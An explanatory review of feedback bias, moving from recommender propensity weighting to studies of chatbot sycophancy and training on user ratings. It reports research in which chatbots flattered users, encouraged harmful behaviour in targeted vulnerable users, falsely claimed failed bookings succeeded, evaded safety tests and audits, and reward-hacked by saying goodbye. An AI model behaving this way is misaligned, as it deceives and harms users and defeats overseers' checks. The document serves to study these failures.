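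Even with directed exploration, an algorithm may show each user only a small part of the catalogue. In *Unbiased Cascade Bandits*, Mansoury, Pechenizkiy and colleagues (2021) used data on films and music to simulate three algorithms that add a bonus to the scores of uncertain items. The one that explored most recommended over 90 per cent of all items to at least one user, but it showed the average user only 18 per cent of the music and 21 per cent of the films. Reducing the bonus for frequently shown items raised both figures to about 35 per cent. Even then, the algorithm has no direct evidence of how a user would react to the rest.

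More random data doesn't always give better recommendations. In *DPR*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2023) mixed increasing amounts of it into the training set for coats, and results improved at first and then got worse. They suggest that some of the bias in ordinary data is useful, for example because it reflects current fashion.

### Where weighting fails

Most items in a large catalogue have tiny propensities for any one user, and an item that the site never displays has a propensity of zero. The swapping experiment measures how much attention each position gets, but it provides no data on items that never make the list. For rarely shown items, the usual fix is to cap the weights. A cap gives these items too little weight, but Joachims and colleagues found it helpful when clicks were scarce. They also found that overestimating small propensities did little damage, while underestimating them could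 make the results worse than using no weights.

The propensities are often unknown. A common shortcut is to estimate an item's exposure from its total clicks, but an item can have many clicks because the site showed it often or because people like it. Xu and colleagues also object that exposure changes every time the system retrains, which a single set of click totals doesn't capture.

Weighting can reduce bias even when the estimated propensities are inaccurate. Gupta and colleagues show that, when true links are rare, weighting leaves less bias than no correction as long as every estimated propensity is below 1 and above π/(2 − π), where π is the true propensity. This lower limit is 5.3 per cent when the true propensity is 10 per cent, and 81.8 per cent when it is 90 per cent.

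Even with perfect propensities, weighting can't correct for exposure that has changed what the user wants. Suppose a new user would click on 20 per cent of crime dramas and 20 per cent of comedies. The site shows crime dramas nine times as often, and after a year the user would click on 30 per cent of them and 15 per cent of comedies. Weighting now gives 30 and 15 per cent, which correctly describes the user's present tastes. A model trained on these figures will recommend more crime dramas, although the user prefers them only because the site showed so many. Placing items randomly on the page doesn't solve this, because the clicks still reflect what the user wants now.

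To measure the change itself, a service would have to give randomly chosen groups of users different recommendations for months and then show all of them the same items.

Such an experiment still wouldn't settle which tastes the service should satisfy. If one group ends up preferring crime dramas and the other comedies, each group's clicks will favour the recommendations it has been getting.

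## How an answer's framing changes its rating: experiments with people

A recommender system can measure how much a film's position affects clicks by showing the film in different places on the page. With a chatbot, the framing that influences the user's reaction is part of the answer itself. An answer may give advice while also praising the question or taking the user's side in an argument, and the user gives a single rating to the whole answer.

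Researchers have studied how ratings change with agreement, praise, confidence, warmth, length and persuasive explanation. Agreement and praise are the main parts of *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Some of these features can change the advice itself as well as its wording. Telling someone who behaved badly that they did nothing wrong changes the advice, while opening with a compliment does not.

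### Taking the user's side

People give higher ratings to a chatbot that takes their side in a quarrel. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments on this, and the final version of the paper (2026) added a third. In two of the three, participants imagined being a person whom users of a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. They read an answer that either defended the person or agreed with the forum. In the other experiment, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

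| Effect of taking the user's side, in points on a seven-point scale | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, named source varied | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the imagined dispute. In these messages, 75 per cent of those who had read the critical answer apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read the defence. Both groups called the chatbot "objective" and "fair" about equally often.

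To test warmth separately, the researchers wrote each answer twice with the same content, once in a neutral, machine-like tone and once in the tone of a close friend. The friendly tone had no significant effect on quality ratings, on willingness to use the chatbot again or on how right participants felt. In the experiment that varied the named source, believing that the AI-written text came from a person raised quality ratings by 0.64 points, although the text was identical. Agreement had raised ratings by the same amount in the first experiment.

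The critical chatbot in these experiments disapproved of the user outright. Cheng and colleagues explain that there was no neutral version because people often took neutral answers as approval. Without one, the experiments can't show whether people reward agreement or penalise criticism.

### More flattery than usual

Two studies that included an ordinary chatbot suggest that much of the difference comes from a dislike of criticism. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared GPT-5.4-mini without special instructions with three altered versions. One put accuracy before agreement, one was gently supportive, and one agreed even when the user was wrong. In one experiment, 200 people each used one of the four versions to discuss policies such as a four-day working week. In another, 198 people each used one to improve emails they had written.

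Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, although its instructions required it to be respectful. The two flattering versions got no higher ratings than the ordinary one. In a separate test, a simulated user kept pressing the chatbot to change its answers to factual questions. The accuracy-first version was right 81.9 per cent of the time, the ordinary one 59.6 per cent and the most agreeable one 8.7 per cent. But another AI model graded the emails as about equally good whichever version people had used. On that task, users may have rated the accuracy-first version lower only because it gave the same help less pleasantly.

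Extra flattery can lower ratings. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people tasks from a set of 30, including investing money and forecasting the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either without a chatbot, after talking to an ordinary one, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. Even so, its advice moved people with opposite leanings closer together, and it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap grew to 59 points, and people found it less useful and less enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing chatbots may already provide about as much validation as users want.

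These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues. Their agreeable chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, so they were comparing roughly normal agreement with open disapproval. Ratings may rise from open disapproval to normal agreement, then level off or fall as agreement increases further.

The point at which they level off probably depends on the conversation. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was picked by 54.6 per cent, compared with the third expected from an even split. People who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Feeling understood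 may matter more in a personal conversation than in a decision about investments.

Trust also depends on the kind of flattery. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people trusted a chatbot less when they found it more obsequious and more when it seemed more excited, while uncritical agreement had almost no relation to trust. Conlon and Schwardmann also cite an experiment by Sun and Wang in which agreement increased trust when it came without flattery. A developer who removes only the gushing compliments could therefore leave in the agreement that distorts the ratings more.

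### When there is a right answer

If a task has a correct answer, researchers can measure approval and correctness separately. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, did this before and after training two small models on approval. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method described earlier.)

One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and earned twice as much when they judged correctly. The other model wrote computer programs, and ten students had ten minutes to check each one. Evaluators approved more of the models' output after training, but it was hardly more correct. The last two columns cover tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training.

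| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong output approved before training | Wrong output approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, preferences from the public site Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the question-answering model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and the evidence it made up was more convincing. One evaluator cited an answer's invented statistics as a reason for agreeing with it. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few simple tests that evaluators tried. Evaluators spent at least as much time on the trained models' output as on output from before training, so carelessness doesn't explain their errors. When Wen and colleagues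 rewarded correctness instead, evaluators approved wrong output far less often.

This experiment can't separate the effect of explanation from that of confidence or length, because training changed the whole answer. Wen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people approved flawed answers that sounded assertive or were long. The models were also much weaker than today's, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors.

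Users can also miss the problem when bad advice affects their own work. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates to repair two faulty machine-learning programs, each with a different chatbot. One chatbot went along with the student's mistaken ideas and the other usually corrected them. On a scale where 0 was the faulty program and 100 was a program with every planted error fixed, students improved the result by 49.3 points with the correcting chatbot and by 4.8 points with the agreeable one.

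The students' ratings of how helpful, reliable and enjoyable the chatbots were did not differ significantly. Of the 24 students, seven noticed a difference related to sycophancy, five noticed some other difference, such as the formatting, and 12 noticed none. Some blamed themselves for asking bad questions. With so few students, the study could have missed a modest difference in ratings, but the ratings did not reflect the large gap in performance.

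The correcting chatbot did score higher on three other survey questions. After using it, students agreed more strongly that it had helped them consider alternative ideas, that they had been mentally engaged in the task and that their program had significantly improved. They could check the improvement against accuracy scores on the screen. Specific questions like these may therefore reveal more than asking whether a chatbot is helpful, at least when users can see the result. However, another model with access to the solutions had identified the student's misconceptions for the correcting chatbot. An ordinary chatbot would lack this help, so the difference between two commercial chatbots could be much smaller.

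Advice can mislead even if every statement in it is true. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to work out a hidden rule about number sequences, which was that all the numbers were even. Of those who saw random examples of the rule, 29.5 per cent discovered it, nearly five times the share among people who used an ordinary chatbot. The chatbot tended to supply examples that fitted the user's current guess. If someone guesses that the numbers must rise by two, then 8, 10, 12 fits both the guess and the real rule, so it doesn't show which is right. A rater who checked each example for accuracy would find no mistake.

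### Ratings in real conversations

Ratings from everyday use show a similar problem, although the evidence is less direct. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined a sample of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for what it calls *disempowerment potential*. A conversation has this potential if it could leave the user with false beliefs, or if the user hands over moral judgements or important personal decisions to the chatbot. Even the most common kind, the risk of false beliefs, was severe in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

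The researchers compared ratings across more than 500,000 conversations in which users had pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share of thumbs-up was above average when the potential for disempowerment was moderate or severe, for all three kinds, and when users appeared to have actually adopted a false belief. It was well below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the chatbot had drafted and then regretting it.

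The last result follows partly from the method, because the researchers often identified such cases from the user's regret. But it shows why the timing of a rating matters. A user may give a drafted message a thumbs-up, send it and regret it the next day. Users who have come to believe something false usually have no reason to change their rating.

The comparison doesn't show that disempowering answers cause higher ratings. People who ask for personal support may be more generous raters, or more likely to press the button when pleased. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area, which rules out some such explanations. But they don't know how the same users would have rated a different answer, and each rating covered a whole conversation.

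Developers can't avoid these problems by measuring how long people keep talking. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from 19 users who had reportedly suffered psychological harm from using chatbots. More than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. Conversations tended to continue much longer after messages expressing romantic interest or friendship. The study shows that long conversations can occur alongside serious harm, but it had no comparison group, so it can't establish how common such harm is or whether those messages prolonged the conversations.

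### Users who notice flattery

Many users recognise flattery and dislike it. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT. Some users tested the chatbot by proposing a deliberately bad business idea or pretending to be someone else. Others put the same question to a rival chatbot or noticed that the answer changed when they reworded the question. They complained that praise wasted their time and made the chatbot less credible.

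Reddit users who discuss flattery aren't typical of everyone who presses thumbs-up. Even people who know about the problem can miss it while concentrating on a task. In Bo and colleagues' interviews, 12 of the 24 students described everyday chatbots giving inconsistent answers to agree with them, yet most of the 24 had just failed to notice this in the experiment. Judging a chatbot is easier when that is the task. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, people asked to rate chatbots for sycophancy clearly distinguished strongly sycophantic ones from less sycophantic ones.

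If users mark down only the flattery they notice, their ratings will discourage extravagant praise but may still favour quiet agreement with a mistake. A chatbot trained on those ratings could become less irritating but no more accurate.

### Is warmth part of a good answer?

Users may be right to rate a warm answer higher. Noshin and colleagues found that people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often wanted and valued affirmation, so reassurance may be the help they came for. Warmth can also make advice easier to use, and two of the students in Bo and colleagues' study said that a friendly tone encouraged them to ask questions. Developers who treat every rating gained by warmth as an error ignore something users have good reason to want.

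How much agreement is appropriate also depends on what the user wants the chatbot to do. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a reply to a letter about their experiments, Cheng and colleagues point out that people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an assistant, and expect different amounts of validation from each. For example, someone who asks for help wording an apology isn't asking for advice on whether to apologise.

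But this defence of warmth doesn't justify telling people they are right when they are wrong. The friendly and neutral answers in Cheng and colleagues' experiment show that a chatbot can deliver criticism warmly. Users may still hear any disagreement as a lack of warmth, as they seem to have done with Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first chatbot. If so, developers can't remove the effect of warmth from the ratings by asking users to score respect and accuracy separately, because disagreement may lower both scores.

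Comfort can also do harm that appears only later. According to *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, people who use a sycophantic chatbot come to find dealing with other people harder and less rewarding. Someone could sincerely rate each conversation highly and still be worse off after months of them. A rating given straight after an answer is good evidence of how the person feels at that moment, which may be close to what the developer wants to measure if the aim is comfort. A developer who wants to know whether the person made a better decision needs other evidence.

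### Separating help from wording

The clearest test combines correct and incorrect answers with plain and flattering wording, and assigns people to the four versions at random. Suppose the average ratings on a seven-point scale are:

| | Plain wording | Flattering wording |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| Incorrect answer | 3.5 | 5.2 |

In this invented example, flattery adds 0.8 points to the rating of a correct answer and 1.7 to that of an incorrect one, so the advantage of being correct falls from 1.5 points to 0.6. An incorrect answer with flattery is also rated higher than a correct one without it, so a reward model trained on these ratings would favour the incorrect answer in that comparison. If flattery added the same amount to both, the better of two answers in the same style would still be rated higher, but a chatbot could gain approval by flattering everyone.

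This design requires someone to check that the rewritten versions give the same advice. Cheng and colleagues kept the advice the same when they compared tones, but not when they compared verdicts, because changing the verdict changes the advice.

Experiments that compare whole chatbots and measure how well people perform, like that of Bo and colleagues, can show that a popular chatbot is unhelpful, but not which feature made it popular. Testing whether a chatbot helps at all also requires a group without one. Conlon and Schwardmann had such a group, but Bo and colleagues did not, so we don't know whether their students would have done better alone than with the agreeable chatbot.

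Neither conversation logs nor an A/B test that records only thumbs-up can show whether a rating reflects how much an answer helped or how it was worded. In logs, users also differ in what they asked for and how they tend to rate.

Even a randomised experiment may lack a clear measure of whether personal advice helped. In the live chats about real conflicts, nobody established who had been at fault. Some participants may have been right to refuse to apologise, in which case the critical chatbot gave the worse advice. To find out which advice helped, researchers would have to contact both people in each conflict months later and ask how things had turned out.

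## Training chatbots on simulated users' feedback

If users give a chatbot higher ratings for flattering or agreeing with them, and a developer trains it on those ratings, users then rate the retrained chatbot's answers and the cycle repeats. Studying this with real people would be expensive, and could be unethical when the conversations are about drugs or violence. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) therefore used language models to simulate the users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

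| Task | Situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user describes a problem such as gambling, drinking or theft | Encourage the behaviour |
| Booking help | The booking tool returns an error that the user can't see | Claim that the booking succeeded, or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice on an action | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time | Leave out the risks, so that more users go ahead |
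| Political questions | A user's question reveals their political views | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Another model wrote about 130,000 opening situations for these tasks. For each rating, a language model read the conversation and a description of the user, then predicted how that user would score the latest answer from 1 to 10. The reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. For example, if the model gave a 7 a probability of 0.5, an 8 a probability of 0.3 and a 3 a probability of 0.2, the reward was 6.5.

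To imitate users who rate only some answers, the researchers treated the top sixteenth of each round's conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, and ignored the rest. They then applied Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that makes approved answers more likely and disapproved ones less likely without a separate reward model. The updated chatbot held the next round of conversations, and training continued until ratings stopped rising.

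The main chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had undergone safety training and rarely gave harmful answers at first. Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds. In one therapy conversation, the trained chatbot praised a pharmacist's plan to take medication from work and sell it to pay for gambling. Problematic behaviour also increased in three sizes of Google's Gemma-2, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

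### When only 2 per cent of users reward harm

In those runs, every simulated user rewarded harmful answers. Williams and colleagues call such users *gameable*. They thought it unrealistic that everyone who wants to talk about a personal problem would be gameable, so they repeated the therapy task with a mixture of users. In conversations about overspending, for example, gameable users wanted the chatbot to affirm their decision, while the others wanted it to tell them not to overspend. The chatbot also saw notes about each user, which described gameable users as gullible or dependent on it and the others as independent.

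Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs*, the researchers' summary on the forum LessWrong, reports that the share of gameable users barely affected how often the chatbot harmed them. It suggests that the number of conversations with gameable users matters more than the share. If so, a chatbot on a large service could learn this behaviour from a very small minority of users, since 2 per cent of a million rated conversations is 20,000 examples.

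An invented example shows why the reward favours treating users differently. Suppose 2 per cent of users are gameable, and encouragement raises their ratings by 4 points but lowers everyone else's by 6. Encouraging everyone would lower the average rating, because more than 60 per cent of users would have to be gameable for it to rise. But if a certain phrase appears in the notes of 80 per cent of gameable users and 0.5 per cent of the others, about 77 per cent of users whose notes contain the phrase are gameable. The chatbot can then raise its average rating by encouraging only those users.

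The chatbot can also identify gameable users from a cue unrelated to any weakness. In a follow-up test with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the notes differed only in that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had from notes about gullibility, perhaps because its safety training made it more careful with people described as gullible. In another test, the two groups had identical opening situations, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by talking to them. It gave harmful answers in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of conversations with the others.

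### Why averages look healthy

Suppose 200 of 10,000 users are gameable. Their average rating rises from 4 to 8 during training, while everyone else's stays at 7. The overall average rises from 6.94 to 7.02, which looks like a small improvement. If 90 per cent of the conversations with gameable users have become harmful, then 180 in every 10,000 conversations are harmful. A random audit of 100 conversations would find about two of these on average, and would find none about one time in six. An auditor who read only badly rated conversations would probably miss them all, because these users liked the harmful answers.

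Standard tests can miss the problem too. Williams and colleagues ran two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. When 2 per cent of users were gameable, the trained chatbot's scores were no different from the original model's, probably because the test questions didn't contain the cue. Under the LessWrong post, one of the researchers guessed that adding the cue to every question would reveal much more. But a developer would first have to know the cue, which could be as arbitrary as a favourite colour.

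Reading the chatbot's reasoning might not help much either. When the researchers asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

### Safety training and filtering

Williams and colleagues tried mixing examples from publicly available safety datasets into each round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when these examples made up three quarters of the data. It improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, however, which could give a developer false confidence.

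They also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data, regardless of the user's rating. This often reduced harm, but none of the four versions worked best in every task. In the booking task, the filter could stop the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking. The judge often missed this subtler behaviour, even though its instructions said that hiding an error from the user was deceptive.

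In the therapy and political tasks, the judge removed much of the harmful material, but the chatbot still learned to produce it. The LessWrong post suggests that the chatbot extrapolated from the conversations that remained. For example, if the judge removes every answer that openly supports gambling, users may still give higher ratings to the slightly more encouraging answers among those left, and training can push the chatbot further in that direction until it supports gambling openly.

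### Users who aren't gullible

Later experiments found similar problems with simulated users who weren't described as gullible. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants that could see the features of three products, while the simulated customers had to ask about them. A purchase scored −1 if the product didn't meet the customer's requirement. If it did, the score was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scored zero.

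When the researchers trained assistants on feedback given straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose but the average purchase score fell below zero, meaning that customers would on average have done better to buy nothing. One assistant claimed that two products had the 8K resolution a customer wanted, although neither did. Training on feedback given after customers had seen a simulated outcome reversed the decline. Real shoppers, like the simulated ones, often know less about a product than the seller does, so this result depends less on an invented weakness than the therapy result does.

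El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found much smaller effects when they trained two models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Twenty simulated people chose between pairs of messages, and the model learned from the ones the majority preferred. Harmful content, such as false claims, increased in nine of ten combinations of model and measure but often remained rare. With one training method, the share of Qwen3-8B's sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.91 to 1.43 per cent, a relative increase of 57 per cent but only about five more pitches in 1,000. The share of its social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66 to as much as 4.79 per cent, while the other model's share fell.

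El and Zou also tested one of the trained models on real people, who preferred its sales pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent. Training on simulated customers had therefore made the pitches more appealing to real people. False claims can't explain much of that gain, because misrepresentation in this model's pitches had risen only from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent.

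### Other models and training methods

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, repeated three of Williams and colleagues' tasks with 11 models of up to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were gameable, and the researchers measured how much more harmful the answers to these users were than the answers to everyone else. In the therapy task, larger models tended to show a smaller difference (rank correlation −0.84), but in the advice and political tasks they tended to show a larger one (0.81 and 0.72).

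To find out why, they made the advice task more like the therapy task. Telling the chatbot it was a therapist was enough to remove the positive correlation. The results came close to those of the therapy task only when the notes also described vulnerable users explicitly and both groups wrote in the same style. Larger models therefore seem better both at responding to a clear warning and at detecting and exploiting a subtle sign that someone wants approval.

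Safety training explained why the larger models resisted becoming harmful in the therapy task. Two mid-sized models without it became about as harmful as the smallest chatbots. But the protection didn't always last. One model with 4 billion parameters showed no increase in harm during the first half of training, then became more harmful than two smaller models from the same family.

The training method may also matter. Williams and colleagues used KTO and picked the highest-rated conversations from a large pool, so a rare harmful answer could influence training if it got a very high rating. Eshuijs and colleagues used GRPO, comparing five answers to the same message. A harmful answer that a model almost never gives is unlikely to be among the five, so training is less likely to reinforce it. These results weaken the original finding for some models and tasks but don't contradict it, and they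 don't show how models that are much larger would respond.

Longer conversations don't prevent the problem either. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a newer model, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, played a patient, and a reward model scored up to four chatbot replies in each conversation. The chatbot exploited the reward model in the same ways as when it trained on single replies.

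### Training on recorded feedback

Training on real people's recorded ratings has produced milder changes. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ratings that 1,500 people had given in 2023, then invited 530 of them back to talk to the trained model. On ten-point scales, training raised sycophancy by 0.50 points and *relationship-seeking*, or acting like a friend, by 0.63. It also made answers more specific, and specificity predicted people's ratings more strongly than sycophancy or relationship-seeking did.

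The researchers also trained a version of the chatbot that adapted to each person's earlier ratings. On average, people rated it only 1.46 points out of 100 higher than the version trained on everyone's ratings together, so treating these users differently did little to improve ratings. The average could hide a different effect on a small group.

Users give explicit feedback less often in everyday conversations. *WildReward* (2026) used an AI model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. About 82 per cent expressed no explicit feedback and 17 per cent were negative, which leaves about 1 per cent positive. Some users complained when the chatbot had correctly refused a sensitive request. A chatbot trained on those complaints could learn to get better feedback by answering requests it should refuse.

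People's reasons for using a chatbot also affect their feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) contrasts WildChat, where people mostly wanted help with everyday tasks, with Chatbot Arena, where people came to compare models. Some users might also give misleading ratings on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) examines this threat when users can influence a model only by rating its answers.

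### How realistic are the simulated users?

Williams and colleagues wrote the simulated users' weaknesses into the instructions for their experiment. They told the model that rated the booking conversations, "The user doesn't like errors." They also told the chatbot that users wouldn't know about an error unless it told them, and the booking tool failed every time. In the advice task, simulated users who took the harmful action had a good experience and could reward the chatbot for it. The experiment therefore shows what a chatbot can learn when ratings favour harmful behaviour, but not how often real ratings do so.

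Williams and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that their result matters as long as a small minority of real users give such ratings. The chatbot would also need to be able to recognise those users, and enough of them would have to leave ratings. Williams and colleagues chose the figure of 2 per cent rather than estimating it. If gameable users were 2 per cent of all users but twice as likely as others to leave a rating, they would provide about 4 per cent of the ratings.

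Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each of their participants to test how well simulated users match real ones. The simulated users' overall preferences among the four chatbots correlated almost perfectly with those of the real participants, although four is a small number for such a test. The simulated users were much worse at predicting individual choices. When they held their own conversations, they picked the same favourite as the real person 32 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. Even when they read the person's real conversations, they matched only 40 per cent of the time. The real participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69 per cent of the time.

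The order of the chatbots also strongly affected the simulated users' rankings. When they held their own conversations, they ranked the first chatbot best 44.9 per cent of the time and the last one 7.2 per cent, although the order was random. Real people showed only a slight preference for the last position. An experiment that doesn't randomise the order could therefore train a chatbot on a preference that real users don't have.

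Simulated users may also make some harms look less likely than they are. In real conversations, more sycophantic messages from users tended to lead to more sycophantic answers, and vice versa. With simulated users, more sycophantic messages led to less sycophantic answers, so the two didn't reinforce each other. However, simulated users were much more alike than real people, especially when discussing their emotional wellbeing. If the gameable ones also resemble each other more than real vulnerable people do, they will be easier for a chatbot to recognise than their real counterparts.

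## Chatbots trained on real users' reactions

Simulated users can show what a chatbot might learn from ratings, but only companies with large services can test this on the public. Several have described doing so, using thumbs-up buttons, heart emojis, accepted lines of code and whether users came back. The best-known attempt ended when OpenAI withdrew a version of its GPT-4o model a few days after release.

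### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT with several rewards at once, including rewards for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

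OpenAI attributes the problem only partly to the ratings. The update also changed how the model used its memory of users and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In an invented example, the existing rewards give a frank answer 0.2 points more than a flattering one. Two changes each add 0.15 points to the flattering answer. Either one alone would leave the frank answer ahead, but together they put the flattering answer 0.1 points ahead, so training favours it.

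Before the release, OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of questions generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. No release test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. Even a sound A/B test can mislead because it compares users' approval, which flattery can raise.

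| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 24–25 April | Released the update to all users |
| 27 April | Concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and changed its standing instructions late that night |
| 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| 2 May | Published its detailed account |

An admission like this is good evidence that the failure happened, since OpenAI had little to gain by inventing it, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. In its shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI put more of the blame on feedback, saying that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". To measure how much the ratings contributed, OpenAI would have to train the same update without them and compare the two versions.

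The company promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

### Meta's heart reactions

Meta ran a comparison that varied only the weight given to users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the company's Meta AI chatbot on "Love" reactions, which users give by holding a finger on a message and choosing a heart. About 0.1 per cent of messages received one.

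The researchers chose hearts partly because they were linked to whether new users stayed. When the share of messages that a new user hearted on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8 per cent higher. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5 per cent higher. These links don't show that earning hearts keeps users, because people who already like chatbots may both give more hearts and stay longer.

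The researchers trained a reward model on a million messages, 100,000 with a heart and 900,000 without. They labelled every message without a heart as negative, so a heart is a detection label as well as an elicited rating. At the usual rate, collecting 100,000 hearts would take about 100 million messages.

The reward model predicted hearts well. The researchers used it to score the answers of ten earlier chatbot versions to the same 10,000 prompts, and the average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts when those versions went live. However, the model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so a company could use it to forecast how many hearts a new version would get but not how accurate its answers would be.

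Han and colleagues then trained three versions that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. All three also had rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3).

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in live heart rate | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
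| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Meta assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million messages. The number of messages with a heart, out of every million, rose from about 1,000 to 1,097 with one version and 1,280 with another. The 95 per cent range for the smaller gain is 0.7 to 18.7 per cent. The calculation treats every message as independent, but one person may have sent many of them, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

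The helpfulness score fell by 4 and 16 per cent, but these percentages are hard to interpret because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. The score comes from a reward model trained on annotators' choices between pairs of answers, so the formula given earlier can convert the drops into expected preference rates. With a drop of 0.07 points, annotators would be expected to prefer the original version's answer about 52 per cent of the time, and with a drop of 0.25 points, about 56 per cent. The live test didn't measure whether users got less help.

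### Learning to say goodbye

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, because people often gave one at the end of a conversation. The user may have been thanking the chatbot for the whole conversation, but the reward model credited the last message. The chatbot then learned to get hearts by saying goodbye. One high-scoring reply to a user's greeting said that it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. The version with the largest weight on hearts repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts ended their answers with a follow-up question about half as often as the original.

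Even so, goodbyes can explain only a little of the increase in hearts. If messages containing "bye" get hearts at twice the average rate, increasing their share from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent would raise the overall rate by about 2 per cent, but it actually rose by 28 per cent. Other ways of closing a conversation may account for some of the rest. Han and colleagues believe the main change was a more cheerful tone, and the rate of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

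Some of the increase could also come from shorter conversations, because the study counted hearts per message. If someone gives one heart in a conversation of ten messages, the rate is 10 per cent. If the chatbot ends the same conversation after eight messages and the user still gives one heart, the rate rises to 12.5 per cent, although the user is no happier.

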